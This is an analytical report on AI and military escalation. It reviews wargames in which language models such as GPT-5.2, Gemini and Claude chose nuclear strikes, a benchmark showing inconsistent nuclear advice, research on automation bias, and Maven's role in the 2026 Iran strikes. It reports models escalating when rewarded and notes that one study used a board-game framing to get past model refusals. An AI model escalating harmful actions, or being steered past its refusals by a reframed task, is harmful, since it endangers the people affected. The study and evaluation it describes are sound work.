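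Payne also added accidents to represent the confusion of war. After any nuclear-level choice, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an option one to three steps higher. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars happened this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen lower but already extreme options. Gemini started the third deliberately.

The models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules do not explain everything. Claude often threatened cities but never began an all-out war. GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. When it played itself without a deadline, the game ran for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. A developer who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it restrained.

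League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, offer a partial check in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* They simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers with AI players that chose their own aims and could make any move. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war broke out only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

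League and Dawson suspect that the goals in a game cause the escalation. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, attribute it to the models' training texts. The classic works on nuclear strategy, including Schelling's and Jervis's, are mostly about threats and resolve, and governments overstate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Far fewer authors have written about how to accept a defeat. Both explanations could be right. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and had changed both the goals and the menu of moves from Payne's design, so they could not tell which mattered. They propose a few hundred runs with a single model to find out. Nobody appears to have published that experiment yet.

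Small changes in instructions can matter as much as the rules. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a country whose enemy had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always won the game, and the instructions never mentioned civilians. Touchent ran each version of the instructions 30 times in each of four languages. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each of three models launched.

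| Position of the nuclear-armed country | Claude Sonnet 4.6, English | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Japanese | Gemini Pro 3.1, English | Gemini Pro 3.1, Japanese | GPT-5.2, English | GPT-5.2, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97 | 90 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Level with its rival | 93 | 17 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 |
| Winning easily | 40 | 0 | 53 | 13 | 100 | 97 |

When Touchent added an instruction to write out all reasoning in English, Claude Sonnet's launch rate for a country that was winning easily rose from 40 to 93 per cent. When the instruction was to reason in Japanese, with the rest of the prompt still in English, the rate was 37 per cent. Touchent had presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use. A model may choose actions in a game that it would refuse to recommend to a government, so these rates are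 a poor guide to real advice. They are good evidence, though, that a model's restraint can depend on wording that an officer would consider unimportant.

### Why an adviser differs from a president

Most nuclear-armed governments say that people will decide on any use of nuclear weapons, so a model is much more likely to summarise intelligence or compare options for an officer than to command a country. As an adviser, it could still make a crisis worse by leaving out a peaceful option or by listing a threat so often that it looks normal.

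*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. It varied the country and the wording and repeated every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time and recommended nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent of answers, depending on the model.

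Part of the gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent arises because the first is a share of decisions and the second a share of games. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 31 decisions per game. If a model had an independent 2 per cent chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the scoring, the deadlines and each player's reactions to an opponent.

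Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked only once would not know that a second run might reverse the advice. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

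The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended nuclear threats or use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because real nuclear doctrines differ, and in some answers the models reasoned from a country's stated policy. But an analyst who used such a model to predict North Korea's behaviour might overestimate the danger, and that kind of misjudgement can lead a government to strike first.

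The benchmark is far from real decision support, because each question was a single multiple-choice item with no chance to ask for more information or consult an ally. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so nobody can tell whether 8 to 22 per cent is higher or lower than the rate for a group of officers. Lamparth and colleagues did compare models with humans, but those models are now several generations old.

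All of these studies are limited by their age. No published wargame appears to cover the strongest models of late 2026, and under the Pentagon's 30-day rule, officers will often use models that no outside researcher has tested in a simulated crisis.

### People who trust machines too much

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Automation bias is the opposite tendency, to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

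Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn measured this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and those with the most experience judged it better.

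This matters for armed forces that are introducing AI quickly, because they will soon have many users with a little knowledge. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences for a wrong answer. Trained officers may be more careful, or less careful if they are under great pressure. The experiment also measured only mistakes in identifying aircraft, which lead to escalation only if someone fires and the other government responds.

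Automation can also affect a crisis by changing what an enemy believes. In *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), Schwartz and Horowitz used survey experiments to show that people can find a nuclear threat more credible when an automated system would carry it out, because a leader who has given up control cannot back down. This supports Schelling's reasoning about commitment, and it is worrying because it gives a weak government a reason to automate. Surveys cannot show whether a leader would accept the risk of an accidental launch to gain that credibility.

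### Speed, signals and lost drones

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes the best-known wargame on how machine speed affects escalation, in which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues had people play an imagined crisis in East Asia. The United States, China and their allies all relied heavily on autonomous weapons, and the speed of those weapons led to escalation that the players had not intended. Wong and colleagues also concluded that machines may be worse than people at recognising an enemy's attempt to calm things down. Because this was a single exploratory game whose designers decided how the machines would behave, it shows that unintended escalation is plausible but not how likely it is.

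Wong and colleagues also thought crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, because a government that puts its soldiers at risk shows that it is serious. But using uncrewed aircraft may also limit escalation. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg had groups of national security professionals respond to a crisis in which the enemy had shot down either a drone or a crewed aircraft. The groups that lost a drone were less inclined to retaliate with force. This fits the June 2019 crisis, in which Trump called off airstrikes on Iran and said it would have made a big difference if someone had been aboard the downed drone.

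Drones may still raise the overall risk if governments use them more freely. Suppose the loss of a drone is half as likely to lead to escalation as the loss of a crewed aircraft, but cheap drones lead to three times as many losses. The total risk then rises by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Lin-Greenberg's games measured what happens after a loss, not how many losses there will be. His drones also had remote pilots, so the games did not cover cases where an autonomous drone fires first and the other side has to decide whether the drone's government meant it to.

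### AI in the war with Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began an air and missile campaign against Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior American officials, the Maven Smart System identified top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons to use against them. Maven used Anthropic's Claude model.

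Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used the two systems to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the pace at more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and report 13,000 strikes in 38 days. The language model's role is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

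Careful checking at that pace needs a large staff. If an analyst takes 30 minutes to review one target, 1,000 targets require 500 hours of work, or about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. Kane and Chaudhry cite a claim that Maven can now support 5,000 targets in a day, which would require more than 300 people. They argue that the Pentagon has expanded its use of AI much faster than its capacity to evaluate it. In May, for example, it allowed leading models from eight companies on its most secret networks, up from one, without a matching increase in testing staff.

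Rushed reviews can let many wrong targets through even if the software rarely makes mistakes. Suppose 20 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong. Reviewers who catch 90 per cent of the errors would let two through, while hurried reviewers who catch 30 per cent would let 14 through. These rates are invented, as the Pentagon has published no error rate for Maven. Staff working without AI also make mistakes, so the useful comparison is with their error rate.

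### The school at Minab

On the first day of the campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. In March, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) described an American military inquiry's preliminary finding that the United States had carried out the attack, though Trump had suggested otherwise. By July, according to the Associated Press (2026), his administration had not directly accepted blame or released any findings. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported in October that the Pentagon would hold its report until after the November elections. No report appears to have come out by early December.

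The number of deaths is uncertain. A UN mission counted 157, The Intercept reported at least 175, and Iranian state media gave 168 children and 14 adults. In all the accounts, most of the dead were children. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Most accounts based on official sources agree that outdated intelligence was a cause. American records still listed the site as a naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times report relayed by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but the analyst's note never reached the people choosing targets because their systems did not share data. Commercial satellite pictures and public information also showed the school. In a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent, an official said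 the failures went back years, long before Claude was connected to Maven.

AI's role in the strike is disputed. Bloomberg, as summarised by EconoTimes, reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) describes the same investigation, in which officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. The newsletter's headline overstates this evidence, because officials named AI as only one of several causes. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited sources who blamed people working with old information. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, but nothing suggests that he took part in the inquiry.

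These accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. Maven could have recommended the site because the record of it was out of date, and an officer could have approved it for the same reason. A person would then have been in control, as policy requires, but that would not have helped because the officer relied on the same outdated record as the software.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says that, according to three CNN sources, the Pentagon's targeting software contained alerts to re-check old intelligence, and staff ignored them for "expediency". If so, the software gave the right warning and staff in a hurry overrode it, which is almost the reverse of automation bias. The sources are anonymous, and only the full report could confirm their claim.

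Central Command has since tightened its targeting checks and begun using more AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This is a reasonable use of AI, though it will help only if someone acts on the results. Software that compared old and new satellite pictures could have found the new walls and separate entrance that showed the building was no longer part of the base.

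### When an error becomes escalation

The strike on Minab was a disaster for the people in the school, but it is weak evidence that AI causes escalation between states. Iran and the United States were already at war, so the mistake could not have started one, and no published account shows that it changed Iran's military decisions.

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. American officials said that they had relied on outdated maps and databases and had meant to hit a Yugoslav supply agency. Many people in China did not believe them, and crowds attacked American diplomatic buildings there, but the two nuclear powers contained the crisis. This happened long before AI chose any targets. AI could increase the number of such errors because it lets a force strike more targets in a day. Whether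 one of them leads to war depends on whom it hits and whether the governments can explain themselves.

Ukraine has more experience with weapons that guide themselves. Both sides jam radio links, so many drones now carry software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and steers the last stretch without the pilot. This makes the drones more effective, but the pilot often cannot stop one after losing the signal. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that a Ukrainian drone developer saw the Minab strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

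The war in Ukraine has also tested how governments react to uncrewed aircraft that cross a border. In September 2025 about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace, and NATO aircraft shot some of them down. Russia denied planning to hit targets in Poland. NATO members held urgent talks and sent more aircraft to the region but did not strike back at Russia. That fits Lin-Greenberg's finding, although NATO had strong reasons to avoid war with Russia whatever had crossed the border.

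### How strong is the case that AI makes escalation likelier?

The evidence of escalation risk is strongest where speed combines with trust in AI. Horowitz and Kahn showed that people with a little knowledge of AI rely on it too much, RAND's wargame players escalated by accident when machines acted quickly, and the reports from Minab describe hurried staff who did not re-check a record. Each piece of evidence is limited, but they come from different methods and point the same way. They mainly support the claim that fast, AI-assisted forces will make more serious mistakes. There is much less evidence that such mistakes lead to war between states.

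The evidence that models are inherently prone to escalate is weaker than the headlines suggested. Models escalate readily when a game rewards it, and much less when they advise or choose their own aims. This is only partly reassuring, because real commanders also set goals and deadlines, and an officer who gives them to a model recreates part of Payne's design.

Some evidence suggests that AI could reduce escalation. Losing a drone provokes people less than losing a crew, and as the studies of cyberspace found, governments often welcome a way to act without killing anyone. AI can also find errors that tired people miss. Advocates of faster adoption can fairly say that nobody has documented a case in which AI turned a crisis into a war.

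That absence is still weak evidence, because there are few cases. Armed forces have used AI heavily in about two large wars, in Ukraine and Iran, and neither has so far led to direct fighting between nuclear powers. Even if each war had a 78 per cent chance of leading to such fighting, there would be about a one in twenty chance that neither did (0.22 × 0.22 ≈ 0.05).

None of these methods can show how a president would treat a machine's advice when a mistake could kill millions. Wargame players and AI models don't face the real consequences of their decisions. Real wars involve real fear, but nobody can rerun the Iran campaign without Maven to see whether its planners would have found the school. Researchers also cannot test the versions of these systems that armed forces have configured with secret data. The Pentagon's inquiry into Minab may contain the best evidence so far on how officers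 use AI under pressure, but it has not been published.
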